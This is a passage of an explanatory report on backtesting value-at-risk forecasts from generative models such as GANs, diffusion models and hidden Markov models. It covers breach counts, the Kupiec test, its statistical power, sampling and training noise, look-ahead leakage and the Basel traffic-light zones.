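# Backtesting value-at-risk forecasts from generative models: breach rates, sub-period failures and the limits of one test

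## Value-at-risk, breaches and generative forecasts

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a number that banks, funds and their supervisors use to express how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. It is the loss that the portfolio will exceed with a stated small probability, the VaR level, over a stated horizon, which is usually one day. Take a portfolio with a one-day 5% VaR of $1 million. If the forecast is right, the chance of losing more than $1 million tomorrow is 5%, so losses of that size should turn up on about one trading day in twenty. How bad those days get is another matter. The loss could be $1.1 million or $30 million without any change in the VaR, which marks only where the worst 5% of outcomes begins. (A companion measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses beyond that point.)

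Statisticians call a threshold of this kind a quantile. Write L_t for the loss on day t, positive when the portfolio loses money and negative when it gains. The 5% VaR for day t is the number VaR_t that satisfies

P(L_t > VaR_t, given the information available on day t − 1) = 0.05.

This makes VaR the 95% quantile of the loss distribution, or equivalently the 5% quantile of the return distribution with the sign flipped. If tomorrow's return has a 5% chance of falling below −2%, the VaR is 2%. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, also reports VaR as a positive loss. Many banks call this threshold a 95% VaR, after the share of days on which the loss stays within it. This report uses the term 5% VaR throughout, meaning a loss that the portfolio should exceed on 5% of days.

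JPMorganChase's *Management's discussion and analysis*, from the American bank's annual report for 2025, reports that its one-day VaR, at roughly the 5% level, averaged $40 million that year, with a low of $25 million and a high of $136 million. The bank attributes the large movements early in the year to a single client-driven equity position. VaR changes when the portfolio changes, but it also changes when markets become more or less volatile while the portfolio stays the same. A forecaster of returns has to get this second kind of change right.

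### Breaches and backtests

A breach is a day on which the realised loss exceeds the VaR forecast. Other writers call it a violation, an exception or an exceedance. The breach indicator records it as a one or a zero:

I_t = 1 if L_t > VaR_t, and I_t = 0 otherwise.

Danielsson (2025), in *Backtesting And Stresstesting*, gives a ten-day example. On day 1 the return is −2.1 against a VaR of 1.9, so I_1 = 1. On day 2 the return is positive, so I_2 = 0. Losses also exceed VaR on day 3 (a return of −5.2 against a VaR of 2.1) and day 6 (−3.7 against 2.2), so the full record is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The loss exceeded VaR by 0.2 on day 1 and by 3.1 on day 3, but the indicator is 1 on both days because it does not record the size of the loss.

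The breach rate is the number of breaches divided by the number of forecast days, which equals the average of I_t. It is 30% in the ten-day example, but ten days are far too few to judge a 5% VaR. JPMorganChase counted 12 breaches in 259 days during 2025, a rate of 4.6%. A correct 5% VaR would produce about 13 breaches on average over that many days.

A backtest compares past forecasts with what then happened. Each forecast must use only data available at the time. This condition can be hard to meet because, as Danielsson points out, the person running the backtest already knows how the past turned out and can keep adjusting the model until its record looks good. The usual safeguard is to hold back some data. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns*, for example, Alswaidan, Jin and Varner (2026) fitted their model to ten years of daily prices for SPY, a fund that tracks the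 S&P 500 index of large American companies, and kept the next 572 trading days for evaluation.

A bank has to define the realised loss it uses in a backtest, because a VaR forecast describes a fixed portfolio, while a trading desk buys and sells during the day and earns fees. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, therefore requires banks to compare the forecast with both the actual result and the hypothetical result if positions had not changed. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that trading within the day can cause breaches that the risk model was not designed to capture, while fee income can hide faults in the model. A backtest on the returns of a stock index largely avoids this problem. The Committee also uses a 1% VaR, so its breaches are rarer.

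### The VaR level and the significance level

A breach rate will almost never equal 5% exactly, even when the forecasts are perfect, so a tester needs a rule for how large a deviation to accept. Statistical tests provide one. Their 5% significance level is unrelated to the 5% expected breach rate.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Vansteenberghe uses the claim that a coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if the coin really is fair, of a result at least as far from an even split as the one observed. If 24 flips give 14 heads, the p-value is 0.41, so there is no reason to doubt the coin. With 20 heads it would be 0.001, and the tester would reject the claim. The tester fixes the cut-off for the p-value in advance, often at 5%, and this cut-off is called the significance level. It is also the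 probability of a false alarm, so someone who tests many fair coins at the 5% level will reject about 5% of them.

For a 5% VaR, the simplest null hypothesis is that the probability of a breach is 5%. The Kupiec test, the standard test of a breach count, measures how far the count differs from what that probability implies. The VaR level is how often losses should exceed the forecast, whereas the significance level is how often the tester is willing to reject a correct model. The two are chosen separately, so one can test a 1% VaR at the 5% significance level.

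Failing to reject a model does not show that it is correct, just as 14 heads in 24 flips does not show that a coin is fair, since a coin that lands heads 55% of the time could easily give the same result. How much evidence a pass provides depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong in a specified way. The Basel Committee calculates this power for a 1% VaR over 250 days, assuming that breaches are independent. A supervisor who rejects every model with five or more breaches will wrongly reject a correct one 10.8% of the time. A model with a true breach probability of 3% instead of 1% will pass 12.8% of the time, so the power against that error is about 87%. The power is only about 56% if the true breach probability is 2%.

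Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more inaccurate models pass. If the supervisor waits for seven breaches, false alarms fall to 1.4%, but the model with the 3% breach probability passes 37.5% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both mistakes rare, so it sorts banks into three zones, with an ambiguous one in the middle. A test's power is also defined only for a specific fault. The same test may be very good at detecting a breach probability that is too high every day and nearly useless at detecting some other fault.

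### Forecasts made of samples

Some models calculate VaR with a formula. If tomorrow's return follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the 5% VaR is 1.645 times 1%, or about 1.6%. A generative model instead produces random samples that imitate the distribution of its data. Its forecast for tomorrow is a long list of possible returns, and the VaR is a quantile of that list.

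Four families of generative model are common in this field. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. One produces samples, the other learns to tell them from real data, and training pushes the samples towards being indistinguishable from real data. A variational autoencoder compresses the data into a few hidden variables and turns random draws of those variables into new data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps, then generates samples by starting from pure noise. A hidden Markov model treats the market as moving between a few unobserved regimes, each with its own distribution of returns, and generates a sample by drawing a regime and then a return within it. Hidden Markov models are much older than the other three and are partly an exception to the rule that generative models have no formula for their forecast distribution, since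 theirs is a weighted average of the regimes' distributions.

Researchers usually compare these models with two simpler methods:

- Historical simulation takes the returns of a recent window, such as the past year, and treats each of them as an equally likely outcome for tomorrow.
- GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, forecasts tomorrow's variance from today's variance and the size of today's surprise.

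Historical simulation and GARCH are both serious benchmarks for generative models. In the European Banking Authority's 2020 benchmarking exercise, 72% of the 54 participating banks said they used historical simulation for VaR, according to the Risk.net article *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*. JPMorganChase also uses it, with a twelve-month window. *Deep generative modeling for financial time series with application in VaR* (Ericson, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared fourteen models on interest-rate data at Wells Fargo and found historical simulation and GARCH among the top performers, alongside one kind of GAN.

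GARCH also has the advantage of fitting on one line. In its most common version,

σ²_t = ω + α ε²_(t−1) + β σ²_(t−1),

where σ²_t is the forecast variance for day t, ε_(t−1) is the previous day's surprise (the return minus its expected value), and ω, α and β are constants that the user estimates from past data. A large move in either direction raises the forecast for the next day. If β is high, the effect then fades slowly.

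### Volatility clustering and conditional forecasts

Such a formula works because returns are, in Vansteenberghe's words, "unpredictable in level, predictable in scale". For a stock index, the expected daily return is around 0.05% and the standard deviation is around 1%, so the direction of tomorrow's move is nearly impossible to forecast. Its likely size is easier to forecast because large moves tend to follow large moves and small moves tend to follow small ones, a pattern known as volatility clustering. Volatile and calm periods can last for weeks or months, and today's volatility is a good guide to tomorrow's.

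Suppose a $100 million portfolio has normally distributed daily returns with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5% in calm markets and 2% in turbulent ones. The correct 5% VaR is then about $0.8 million on a calm day and about $3.3 million on a turbulent day. A constant forecast of $2 million is too high in calm markets, where losses almost never exceed it and it ties up capital unnecessarily. It is too low in turbulent markets, where losses exceed it on about one day in six.

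Conditional forecasts change with recent market information, unlike unconditional ones, and the same fitted model can often produce both. In the hidden Markov model of Alswaidan and colleagues, unconditional simulation draws the starting regime from the long-run distribution, which weights each regime by the share of days the market spends in it. Their VaR forecasts instead use the model's running estimate of which regime the market is in now. Both methods use the same distribution within each regime but weight the regimes differently, and the difference is large in the middle of a crisis.

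Historical simulation falls between unconditional and conditional forecasting. Its window moves forward every day, so the forecast changes, but each day in the window counts equally, so a long calm period can outweigh a few recent volatile days. Vansteenberghe therefore classes the method as unconditional and warns that it produces long runs of breaches after a jump in volatility. JPMorganChase similarly cautions that its own number of breaches can differ from the expected number when current volatility differs materially from that of the previous twelve months. Filtered historical simulation is a common remedy. It divides each past return by that day's volatility and multiplies the result by the volatility forecast for tomorrow, which makes the forecast conditional.

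A neural network has no such mechanism unless its designers provide one. Ericson and colleagues gave their networks the previous ten days of data as input. They excluded unconditional generators because they thought it important for a return forecast to depend on the current volatility regime. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) included an unconditional generator in a comparison on nine American stocks, with data from 1984 to 2025. At the 5% level, that generator had a breach rate of 1.2%, which makes it far too cautious. Test days calmer than the training days would tend to produce such a result, though other faults could also produce it.

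That error showed up in the overall breach rate, but not every error does. The forecaster who always reports $2 million has a breach probability near zero on calm days and near 16% on turbulent ones. If a little under a third of the days are turbulent, the overall breach rate is 5%. A forecaster who correctly reports $0.8 million on calm days and $3.3 million on turbulent ones has the same overall rate, even though the first forecaster is wrong every day. It is therefore unclear how much we can learn about a forecaster from a breach rate near 5%.

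## From generated samples to a record of breaches

A backtest of a generative model repeats the same steps for every day of the test period. Suppose the portfolio is worth $100 million, the model draws N = 1,000 samples a day, and the tester wants a 5% VaR for day t.

1. After the close on day t − 1, the tester gives the model its inputs, such as the last ten daily returns.
2. The model draws 1,000 possible outcomes for day t. If the portfolio depends on several prices or interest rates, each outcome contains a value for all of them, so the draws also reflect how they move together.
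3. The tester revalues the portfolio under each outcome, which gives 1,000 possible losses.
4. The tester sorts the losses from largest to smallest and takes the 50th, say $1.7 million. This is the VaR.
5. After the close on day t, the tester calculates the realised loss on the same positions and records a 1 (for a loss of $2.1 million, say) or a 0 (for a loss of $0.9 million).
6. The real return for day t joins the data, and the procedure starts again for day t + 1.

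After 250 days the tester has 250 VaR forecasts and a string of 250 ones and zeros.

Step 3 is trivial for a fund that tracks an index, since the loss is minus the return times the portfolio's value. For a portfolio of options, the tester has to reprice every contract in every scenario. Siven, Lins and Szymkowiak-Have (2008), in *Value-at-Risk Computation by Fourier Inversion with Explicit Error Bounds*, call this repricing the main bottleneck in VaR calculations by simulation. A common shortcut replaces the pricing formulas with a quadratic function of the price changes, but this can cause breaches even if the model's distribution of prices is right. The computing time for repricing also limits how many samples a bank can use, and with few samples the VaR is noisy.

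### Sampling error in the quantile

Even a perfect model gives an imperfect VaR if the VaR comes from a finite number of samples. Suppose that the model's distribution is exactly right and its N draws are independent. The realised loss is then one more draw from the same distribution, so among all N + 1 losses it is equally likely to take any rank. It exceeds the k-th worst sample only if it is among the k worst of the N + 1. Hence

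expected breach probability = k/(N + 1),

whatever the shape of the distribution. The 50th worst of 1,000 samples gives 4.995%, and the 5th worst of 100 gives 4.95%.

Textbook methods differ slightly on which sample to take. Siven and colleagues multiply N by the VaR level and round up, which gives the 50th worst of 1,000. *GARCH density and functional forecasts* (2018) rounds the product down and adds one, which gives the 51st. The choice changes the expected breach probability by only 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 samples, but by about one point with 100, from 4.95% to 5.94%.

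These are averages over all the samples the model might have drawn. On a particular day the samples may happen to include too many large losses, which makes the VaR too high, or too few, which makes it too low. The true breach probability that day therefore scatters around its expected value p = k/(N + 1), with

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)/(N + 2)).

The table shows this error for a 5% VaR, together with the resulting error in the VaR itself if returns are normally distributed.

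| Samples per day | Standard deviation of the breach probability | Standard deviation of the VaR, relative to its size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 1.3% |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. Siven and colleagues calculated that a 1% VaR needs about 65,000 samples to keep the true breach probability within 0.1 percentage points of its target with 99% probability. By the same formula, a 5% VaR needs about 315,000.

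Drawing only 100 samples a day adds noise to a forecaster's VaR but barely affects the breach record. The noise might make the true breach probability 3% on Monday and 7% on Tuesday, but before the model draws its samples, the probability is 4.95% on both days. If the model draws fresh samples every day, the breaches are also independent. The number of breaches in 250 days then has exactly the same distribution as it would with a noiseless VaR at the 4.95% level. In both cases chance moves the breach rate by about 1.4 percentage points, and no test that uses only the ones and zeros can distinguish the two forecasters.

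The noise still makes the VaR a poor basis for a trading limit, because the VaR of an unchanged portfolio in an unchanged market would typically jump by more than a tenth from one day to the next. The quantile score does penalise such noise, because it also depends on how far the forecast lies from the outcome.

All this depends on drawing fresh samples for each forecast. Some programs reset their random number generator before each forecast so that others can reproduce the results. If the model then scales the same 1,000 random numbers by each day's volatility, it repeats the same proportional error every day. An unlucky set might give a breach probability of 5.7% throughout, and a longer backtest would only estimate that rate more precisely.

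Errors in fitting the model also persist however many samples are drawn. *Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016) backtested a VaR that treats the estimated mean and variance of a normal distribution as the true values. On 4,000 days of NASDAQ data it had 241 breaches where 200 were expected, an excess of about three standard deviations. An estimator that allows for the uncertainty in the mean and variance removed the excess. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) finds that such plug-in estimates systematically understate risk, and by more when samples are small and extreme losses are common.

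### Training noise

Neural networks add another source of error. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each using a random part of the data, and the generated distribution keeps shifting a little even after the overall fit has settled. Two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from the same training run may therefore produce nearly identical typical days but noticeably different bad days, because the training data contain few observations in the tail.

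Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, propose pooling samples from several checkpoints as a simple remedy. They draw 50 samples from each of 20 checkpoints in the later part of training, instead of 1,000 from one checkpoint, and estimate the VaR from the pooled samples. This requires no retraining or additional samples.

Their theory explains when pooling should work. In slightly simplified form, the mean squared error of the VaR is

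[b² + v/K_eff + p(1 − p)/N] / f².

Here b is the persistent bias, which is the checkpoints' average error in the probability of a loss beyond the true VaR. v is the variance of the individual checkpoints around that average, and K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints. The third term is the sampling noise from the previous section. Dividing by f², the squared density of the true distribution at the VaR, converts errors in probability into errors in the size of the loss.

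Pooling checkpoints can reduce the error caused by scatter between them, but it cannot remove the bias b. Suppose that b is 0.5 points, that checkpoints scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that N is 1,000. The typical error in the breach probability is then about 2.2 points with one checkpoint and 1.0 with twenty independent ones. If all twenty checkpoints make the same error, K_eff is 1 and pooling does not reduce the error.

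Zhao and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data from a process with a known distribution and on prices of five NASDAQ-traded assets at nine-second intervals. For the market data, they trained on November 2019 and tested on the first week of December. They applied 65 simple trading strategies to the real and generated price paths, then measured the average relative error in the 5% VaR and expected shortfall of the strategies' profits. They tried a diffusion model, a standard GAN (WGAN) and a GAN designed to reproduce tail risk (Tail-GAN).

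| Average error | Synthetic, one checkpoint | Synthetic, pooled | NASDAQ, one checkpoint | NASDAQ, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 7.7% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 10.6% |
| Tail-GAN | 5.1% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| WGAN | 17.3% | 16.6% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
| Historical simulation | 3.4% | – | 11.4% | – |

Pooling halved the diffusion model's error (the paper also gives the pooled NASDAQ figure as 10.8%) and hardly helped the two GANs. The diagnostics fit the theory. The effective number of checkpoints was 95% of the actual number for the diffusion model but 15% for Tail-GAN, whose checkpoints made much the same errors. WGAN's checkpoints mostly erred in the same direction. Even with pooling, the diffusion model only about matched historical simulation, which requires no training.

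The paper also applies the Kupiec coverage test, which rejected the single-checkpoint diffusion model in 53.62% of cases and the pooled version in 20.26%. These rates come from 100 repeated trials on synthetic data, not from forecasts made on successive dates, so they do not show whether the model would have adjusted its VaR as markets changed. The test also rejected the paper's reference, called the Oracle, in 16.32% of cases, well above the usual 5% rate of false alarms. Sampling error may explain this. If each trial computes one VaR from 1,000 perfect samples and checks it against 1,000 new outcomes, the VaR and the breach count contribute equal amounts of noise, and a test that accounts only for noise in the breach count will reject about 17% of the time.

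In a dated backtest, the effect of training noise depends on how often the tester retrains the network. If the tester uses a single checkpoint for the whole test period, that checkpoint's error affects every forecast and shifts the overall breach rate. Retraining replaces the error with a new one, so over many retrainings the errors partly cancel in the breach rate, although each day's VaR remains as noisy as before.

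### Look-ahead leakage

Everything so far assumes that the forecasts used only past data. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) defines look-ahead bias as the use of information that was not available at decision time. This bias can enter a model in less obvious ways than feeding it tomorrow's return.

One is to split the data at random. Consider a network that forecasts each daily return from the previous ten. Each example is a window of eleven days, and neighbouring windows share ten of them. If the tester assigns windows to training and testing at random, the return to be forecast in a test window may also be an input in up to ten training windows. The training data will also include days just before and after most test days, so the network can learn how volatile a given month was before it is tested on that month. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends the standard remedy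 of training on the past and testing on the future.

A random split overstates some models' performance more than others'. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) compared random and chronological splits for a regression that forecasts the volatility of SPY, an S&P 500 fund. The regression explained 21.2% of the variance under random validation and 21.1% under chronological validation, so the leak made almost no difference here. But the model was a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which has little capacity to memorise individual days. A large generative network has much more, so this result does not show that a random split would be safe for one.

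Preprocessing can also leak future data into a forecast. Many networks need inputs on a standard scale, so the tester divides returns by their standard deviation. If that standard deviation comes from the full dataset, a forecast for 2019 already reflects the turbulence of 2020. Hidden Markov models carry a similar risk. When Alswaidan and colleagues fit their model, they calculate the probability of each regime on each day from the whole training period, including later days. That is legitimate for fitting, but using those probabilities in a backtest would let a crash on day t raise the VaR forecast for the same day. Their forecasts need the running estimate, calculated from earlier days only.

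Pretrained models are harder to check. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that language models memorise financial values from before their training cutoff. Removing the test series from a general-purpose forecasting model's training data may not be enough. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of the German DAX and the S&P 500, which move closely together in crises. A model trained on the DAX through March 2020 has information about that month's crash in New York, even if its training data contain no American prices. The safest comparison uses a separate model version for each date, trained only on earlier data, as *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) does with annual versions.

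### Tuning on the test period

A chronological split does not prevent the repeated adjustment that Danielsson warns about. A model with a true breach probability of 7% has about a 10% chance of showing 12 or fewer breaches in 250 days, which would make it look like an excellent 5% VaR model. If the tester tries ten such models with independent records, the chance that at least one looks this good is about two in three.

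Variants of one model share most of their errors, so ten variants amount to fewer than ten independent attempts. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Nikolopoulos simulated the tuning of a trading model on returns that were pure noise, with 400 combinations of settings. These were equivalent to about three independent attempts, by a measure based on their correlations. In 88% of simulations, the best combination still looked statistically significant on the data used to choose it. On later data, it looked significant in 4.7% of simulations, about what chance alone would produce.

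The tester should therefore choose all settings, including the checkpoint, using only the training period, for example by fitting the model on the earlier years and comparing variants on the last year. Someone who saves 200 checkpoints and reports the one with the best breach rate in the test period has tuned on that period, even if each checkpoint used only past data.

### Overlapping horizons

To forecast a VaR over ten days instead of one, the model generates ten-day paths and the tester sorts their total losses. If the tester makes such a forecast every day, consecutive ten-day losses share nine of their ten daily returns. One very bad day therefore enters ten of these losses and can cause as many as ten breaches in a row, even if every forecast was correct.

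The effect can be calculated for independent, normally distributed daily returns and a correct 5% VaR. After one breach, the probability of another the next day is about 64%. The breach rate over 250 forecasts has a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for one-day forecasts, so the 250 forecasts contain about as much information as 45 independent ones. At the 5% significance level, a test that assumes independent breaches would reject this correct model roughly 40% of the time.

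Daily forecasts of ten-day losses cover overlapping periods, which produces runs of breaches even when the model reacts quickly to volatility, so the runs are not evidence that it reacts too slowly. The tester can either use only every tenth forecast, which leaves about 25 a year, or keep them all and use a test that allows for the overlap.

Long horizons also let test data leak into training. If the last training example is a ten-day return that starts the day before the test period, nine of its days fall inside that period. Leaving nine days between the start of the last training return and the test period prevents this.

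### Fitting once or refitting

The tester must also decide how often to update the model's parameters. Alswaidan and colleagues fitted their model once and left it unchanged for the whole test period. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), a study of the Canadian-US dollar exchange rate, instead refits its models before every monthly forecast, using all the data up to that point. Both designs avoid look-ahead if the tester carries them out correctly.

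A model fitted once can still produce conditional forecasts because its inputs change every day. But its parameters stay fixed, so they cannot adjust to the size of losses in test-period market conditions that were missing from the training data. Refitting allows that adjustment, and Alswaidan and colleagues recommend it after finding that quarterly refits brought their simulated returns closer to later data for a panel of 30 shares. The tester can either add new data to the old or drop the oldest days as new ones arrive. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves fewer extreme days for estimating the tail.

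A backtest of a model fitted once gives evidence about one set of parameters, while a backtest with refitting gives evidence about a procedure, including the data window, the training method and the refitting schedule. A bank that wants to rely on the record of a refitted model has to keep following the same procedure. A tester who tries monthly, quarterly and yearly refits and reports the one with the best breach rate has again tuned a setting on the test period.

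## The Kupiec test and what it can detect

The simplest way to judge a string of ones and zeros is to check whether the number of ones is plausible, ignoring their order. For a 5% VaR over 250 days, 12 or 13 breaches would be ideal and 40 would be alarming, but 18 is harder to judge. Kupiec (1995) proposed a test for this question in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper.

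### From a breach count to a verdict

Suppose that the breach probability is the same number π every day and that breaches on different days are independent. The probability of a particular record with x breaches in T days is then

L(π) = π^x (1 − π)^(T−x).

Statisticians call this the likelihood of π. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives x/π = (T − x)/(1 − π), and hence π = x/T. The observed breach rate is therefore the breach probability that makes the record most likely. The test compares this best-fitting probability with the VaR level p that the forecaster promised:

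LR = 2 ln[L(x/T) / L(p)] = 2[x ln((x/T)/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − x/T)/(1 − p))].

LR is zero when the breach rate equals p and grows as the rate moves away from p in either direction. (If there are no breaches, the first term is zero.)

If the true breach probability is p and T is large, LR approximately follows the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. A standard normal variable lies more than 1.96 from zero 5% of the time, so LR exceeds 1.96² = 3.84 about 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects the model at the 5% significance level when LR is above 3.84, and at the 1% level when LR is above 6.63.

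The hidden Markov model of Alswaidan and colleagues had 35 breaches in 572 days. A correct 5% VaR would produce 28.6 on average over the same period.

1. The breach rate is 35/572 = 0.06119, which is 1.2238 times the VaR level. The logarithm of 1.2238 is 0.20194, and 35 times that is 7.068.
2. The share of days without a breach is 537/572 = 0.93881, which is 0.98822 times the expected 0.95. The logarithm of 0.98822 is −0.011848, and 537 times that is −6.362.
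3. The sum is 0.706, and doubling it gives LR = 1.41.

Since 1.41 is below 3.84, the model passes. The p-value is 0.23, so a correct model would do at least this badly in nearly a quarter of backtests of the same length.

By the same calculation, with 35 breaches in 572 days, the test would accept any promised breach probability from about 4.3% to 8.3%. The record is therefore consistent with the 5% the forecaster promised, but also with 8%.

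### Acceptance ranges

The tester can work out in advance which breach counts will pass. The table gives the ranges at the 5% significance level.

| VaR level | Days | Expected breaches | Accepted breaches | Accepted breach rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 12.5 | 7 to 19 | 2.8% to 7.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 17 to 35 | 3.4% to 7.0% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 38 to 64 | 3.8% to 6.4% |
| 1% | 250 | 2.5 | 1 to 6 | 0.4% to 2.4% |
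| 1% | 500 | 5 | 2 to 9 | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 to 16 | 0.5% to 1.6% |

A year of data is very little for the Kupiec test. Over 250 days, a 5% VaR can have a breach rate anywhere from 2.8% to 7.6% and still pass, and quadrupling the data only roughly halves the width of that range. The ranges for a 1% VaR are narrower in percentage points but wider relative to the VaR level. Over 250 days, the highest accepted breach rate is 2.4 times the VaR level for a 1% VaR and about 1.5 times for a 5% VaR.

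The 5% false-alarm rate is also only approximate, because breaches come in whole numbers and 250 days is not a large sample. The exact binomial probabilities give a rate of 5.9% for a 5% VaR and 9.5% for a 1% VaR. The Basel Committee's binomial tables show that a correct 1% VaR has no breaches in 8.1% of 250-day periods. LR is then 5.03, so the test rejects the model. It also rejects the model in the 1.4% of periods with seven or more breaches, which accounts for the rest of the 9.5%.

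### Power, and what a pass is worth

Suppose losses exceed a model's 5% VaR with a true daily probability of 7.7%. A portfolio manager relying on the model would see about 19 such days a year instead of 12 or 13. With 250 days of data, the model passes the Kupiec test 53.7% of the time, so the test's power against this fault is 46.3%.

A correct model passes 94.1% of the time. A pass is therefore 0.941/0.537 = 1.75 times as likely from the correct model as from the one with the 7.7% breach probability. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the backtest should put the probability of the correct one at 64% after a pass, which is not much of a change. Longer backtests do better:

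| Days | Correct model passes | Model with 7.7% breach probability passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 94.1% | 53.7% | 1.75 |
| 500 | 94.6% | 31.4% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 6.6% | 14 |

A rejection is stronger evidence, because over 250 days the test is about eight times as likely to reject the model with the 7.7% breach probability as the correct one.

These ratios use only the pass-or-fail result, but the breach count contains more information. Twelve breaches in 250 days are 5.4 times as likely if the breach probability is 5% as if it is 7.7%. Nineteen breaches also pass, but they are 4.7 times as likely under 7.7%, so this pass should make the tester trust the model less. A paper that reports only "passed Kupiec" therefore leaves out most of the information from its backtest. The 35 breaches in 572 days are hardly informative by this measure, since they are only 1.4 times as likely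 under 5% as under 7.7%.

The Kupiec test's power depends on how far the true breach probability is from the nominal one. For a 5% VaR, the test is good at catching large errors. A model with a true breach probability of 10% passes only 12% of 250-day backtests. But detecting a true breach probability of 6% with 80% power would take about 3,900 days, or more than fifteen years of daily data. Excessive caution is also hard to detect in a year. A model with a breach probability of 2.5%, half the nominal rate, passes 43% of the time.

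For a 1% VaR, the Kupiec test usually misses even a doubling of the breach probability. According to the Basel Committee's tables, a model with a true breach probability of 2% has between one and six breaches in about 76% of 250-day periods, and all of these periods pass the test. *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, written around the time US banks began using VaR models to set their capital in 1998, already looked for an alternative to tests of this kind because of their low power.

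### What clustering does to the test

All these figures assume that breaches are independent. This follows if one-day forecasts are correct every day, because the breach probability is then 5% whatever has happened so far. The assumption fails if the forecasts are correct only on average.

Suppose the breach probability is 20% on the day after a breach and 4.2% on other days. The long-run breach rate is then 5%, as promised, but breaches tend to come together. The correlation between one day's breach indicator and the next is ρ = 0.20 − 0.042 = 0.158, and over a long backtest the variance of the breach count grows by a factor of about

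(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 1.38.

The standard deviation of the breach count over 250 days rises from 3.4 to 4.0. The test still uses the cut-off for independent breaches, so it rejects this forecaster about 10% of the time, roughly double the stated rate. The 250 days contain about as much information on the long-run breach rate as 180 independent days would.

Volatility regimes can have a much larger effect. The forecaster who always reports $2 million has a breach rate of 5% only on average over calm and turbulent markets. If calm and turbulent spells each last several years, the forecaster has almost no breaches in a calm year and about 40 in a turbulent one. The test then rejects the forecaster in nearly every year, although the long-run breach rate is exactly right.

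These rejections are false alarms if the tester wants to know only whether the long-run breach rate is 5%. If the tester wants to know whether the VaR is right each day, the rejections are correct, but the test does not produce them reliably. In a test period with the usual mix of calm and turbulent days, the same forecaster would have about 5% breaches and pass. The Kupiec test cannot distinguish this forecaster from one that is right each day because it ignores the dates of the breaches. Christoffersen's test uses some of that information by checking whether one breach makes another more likely the next day.

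### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors use a simpler rule than Kupiec's. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version in force in August 2026, a bank compares its one-day 1% VaR with its results over the last 250 trading days. The number of breaches puts it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
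| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Many researchers call the middle zone yellow. The multiplier scales the capital that the bank's own models require, so breaches cost the bank money. In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use its model. If the bank fails to produce a VaR or a profit figure for a day, that day counts as a breach, so the bank can't hide a bad day by leaving out a figure.

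The boundaries come from the binomial distribution. The amber zone starts at the first count k for which a correct model would have k or fewer breaches at least 95% of the time. For five breaches this probability is 95.88%. The red zone uses the same rule with 99.99%. The Basel Committee bases the size of the penalty on the increase in VaR needed to restore a 1% breach probability. Five breaches in 250 days suggest a probability of 2%, and if losses are normally distributed, VaR must rise by about 13% to bring that down to 1%. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 is an increase of 13%. The Committee set its increments partly to allow for fatter tails, which would call for larger increases.

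The traffic light and the Kupiec test disagree in both directions. A bank with six breaches is in the amber zone but passes the Kupiec test, with LR = 3.56. A bank with no breaches is in the green zone but fails the Kupiec test. The traffic light reacts sooner to too many breaches because it tests only for that.

The limits for individual trading desks are much looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 breaches of its 1% VaR, or more than 30 of its 2.5% VaR, in twelve months. According to the Committee's binomial tables, a desk with a true breach probability of 4% instead of 1% would stay within the 12-breach limit 79.5% of the time. Staying within these limits is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, although the limits can catch a very inaccurate one.

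Under the Basel framework, banks now calculate capital from expected shortfall but still use VaR for backtesting. American rules still based capital on VaR in early December 2026. In March, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on expected shortfall, because it accounts better for tail risk. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that the central bank was preparing to finalise its capital rules. The investor newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives 10 December as the date of the vote.

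### The cost of looking only for too many breaches

A supervisor has good reason to ignore excessive caution. A VaR that is too high makes the bank hold more capital than it needs, which costs shareholders money but does not endanger depositors. However, a green result can be nearly meaningless to anyone who wants to know whether a forecast is accurate.

*Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025) provides an extreme case. It compares ten traditional VaR models with three dynamic Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models of how variables, here 41 economic and financial ones, influence one another from one day to the next. Each model produced 7,286 daily forecasts of the ten-day 1% VaR of the S&P 500, from March 1991 to February 2020.

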